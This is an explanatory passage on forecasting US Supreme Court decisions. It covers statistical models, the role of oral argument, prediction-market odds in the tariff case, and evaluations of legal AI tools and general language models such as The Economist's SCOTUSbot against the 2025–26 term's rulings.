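Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases, and compares the first with the 0.35 that someone would get by declaring every reversal certain. That baseline is weak because it claims certainty when the base rate is only 65%. The model still does better than a forecast that gives every vote a 65% chance of reversal, which would score 0.23, or every case a 73% chance, which would score 0.20, but by much less.

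For individual votes, the model's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average, which is fairly good. The case forecasts look too cautious. The probabilities of reversal averaged about 65% and roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A well-calibrated forecaster with that spread would name the right winner in about 68% of cases on average, or 38 of the 56. The model got 46, which such a forecaster would reach by luck only about 1% of the time. The model was also right in every case where it gave one side at least a 75% chance of winning.

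So either the model's probabilities were too cautious or the test term was unusually favourable to it. If they were too cautious, one possible cause is that Stiglitz made the shared influence in the simulations too strong, which would pull the case probabilities towards 50%. This caution would matter to a lawyer deciding whether to settle, since a 65% chance of winning and an 80% chance can justify very different offers.

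### What oral argument adds

When Stiglitz retrained the model without information from oral argument, its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% for votes and from 82% to 71% for winners. The retrained model picked the winner in 40 of 56 cases, one fewer than always predicting reversal would have. The original model's advantage over that baseline therefore depended entirely on information from oral argument.

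Information from oral argument raised the model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but made little difference for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Without that information, the model got only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes right. Muzyka, who relies mainly on oral arguments, also finds Sotomayor and Jackson easy to read and Thomas and Barrett reserved, but finds Alito easy to read too.

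Forecasters usually look at which side the justices treat more harshly. Roberts studied 28 cases and found that the side that received more questions lost in 86% of them. Muzyka pays particular attention to friendly questions, on the theory that justices press both sides on weak points but rarely help the side they will vote against.

The tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, shows how quickly an argument can change a forecast. The Court had to decide whether an emergency powers law allowed the president to impose tariffs. People bet more than $10 million on the outcome at Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability, so a price of 40 cents means about a 40% chance.

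Traders' odds of a government win barely moved when the two sides filed their briefs. The odds were about 40% on the morning of the argument, fell as low as 18% before the challengers' lawyer began to speak, and later settled at around 25%. The drop from 40% to 25% reduced the entropy of the traders' forecast from 0.97 bits to 0.81. The odds rose to the mid-30s during the wait for a decision and then dropped again. In February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs.

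The market favored the outcome that occurred, but one case can't show that 25% was the right probability. Outcomes that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen one time in four. The fall in the odds also doesn't show that the argument changed any justice's mind, because the questions may have revealed what the justices already thought.

Feldman cites *Chatrie*, a phone-location case, as an example of a misleading oral argument. Reporters expected the police to win, but the Court sided with Chatrie 6–3. Justices may ask tough questions because they doubt one side, want to test how far a rule would go or hope to persuade a colleague. A forecaster who treats every tough question as a sign of how the justice will vote will sometimes be wrong about several justices at once.

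Three AI tools for lawyers did better with much the same evidence. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test of CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. Each tool received the petition, the main briefs, part of the case record and the argument transcript. All three predicted a win for Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, in results published on June 17, before the ruling.

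According to Bomboy, the dissenters were Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The two tools that predicted 5–4 were therefore wrong only about Kavanaugh, and the third was wrong only about Barrett. Each tool predicted eight of the nine votes correctly, while predicting the usual ideological line-up would have got six right.

Predicting the winner is less impressive, since Chatrie was the petitioner and the simplest baseline always picks the petitioner. But 14 of the 15 appeals judges had voted to uphold the ruling against Chatrie, which could easily have misled a forecaster. This was a single case, and each tool ran only once.

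### General-purpose language models

A forecaster no longer needs to train a special model. Stiglitz describes how Amit Haim and colleagues (2026) prompted several existing language models to predict the October 2023 term. The models predicted the winner correctly in 76% to 82% of cases, slightly below the crowd's 83%. The best of them was about as accurate as the Experience Model, although the two were tested on different terms. Tests on past terms need a language model whose training data ends before the decisions, because a model trained on them can reproduce the outcomes instead of predicting them.

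*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the October 2025 term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds.

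Forecasters can lose accuracy by expecting too many splits. In the 38 unanimous and party-line cases described earlier, someone who knew which side the six Republican appointees would take would have got 89% of votes right by always predicting unanimity, but 78% by always predicting a party-line split. A forecaster relying on ideology would probably have missed several of the term's decisions. In *United States v. Hemani*, all nine justices agreed that the government could not prosecute a drug user under a particular gun law. *Chiles v. Salazar*, on therapy intended to change a minor's gender identity or sexual orientation, was decided 8–1.

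The Economist's SCOTUSbot also uses language models. Village, an Irish magazine, reports that the first version read the briefs and arguments and ran each case ten times. A later version builds a "digital twin" of each justice from their votes, speeches and writings. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) published some of its forecasts on May 28, about a month before the term ended, so we can score them against the decisions that Bomboy lists:

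| Case | SCOTUSbot's forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump v. Cook* (removing a Federal Reserve governor) | Trump loses 7–2 or 6–3 | Trump lost 5–4 |
| *Trump v. Barbara* (birthright citizenship) | Trump loses 8–1 | Trump lost, with Thomas and Gorsuch among those who disagreed |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (removing a trade commissioner) | Trump wins | Trump won 6–3 |

The bot named all three winners. Trump asked the Court to act in all three cases and won only one, so always choosing the petitioner would have been right once. The bot predicted more agreement among the justices than there was in *Cook*, and apparently in *Barbara* too, which is the opposite of the mistake that Stillwell and Harrington found. In both cases, the justices had sounded sceptical of the government at oral argument, so many human observers would probably have picked the same winners. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26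 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with the bot in forecasting cases from the term. Such a contest is a better test than a handful of headline cases, provided that both sides forecast at the same time.

The four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may not share their weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on general questions about future events. Blackman thinks that anyone can now get a far more accurate prediction from an AI agent than the old algorithm gave, but he provides no figures. Past terms are of little use for checking this, because the training data of a model trained in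 the autumn of 2026 may include every decision up to that summer. The first fair test of such a model is the term that began in October 2026.
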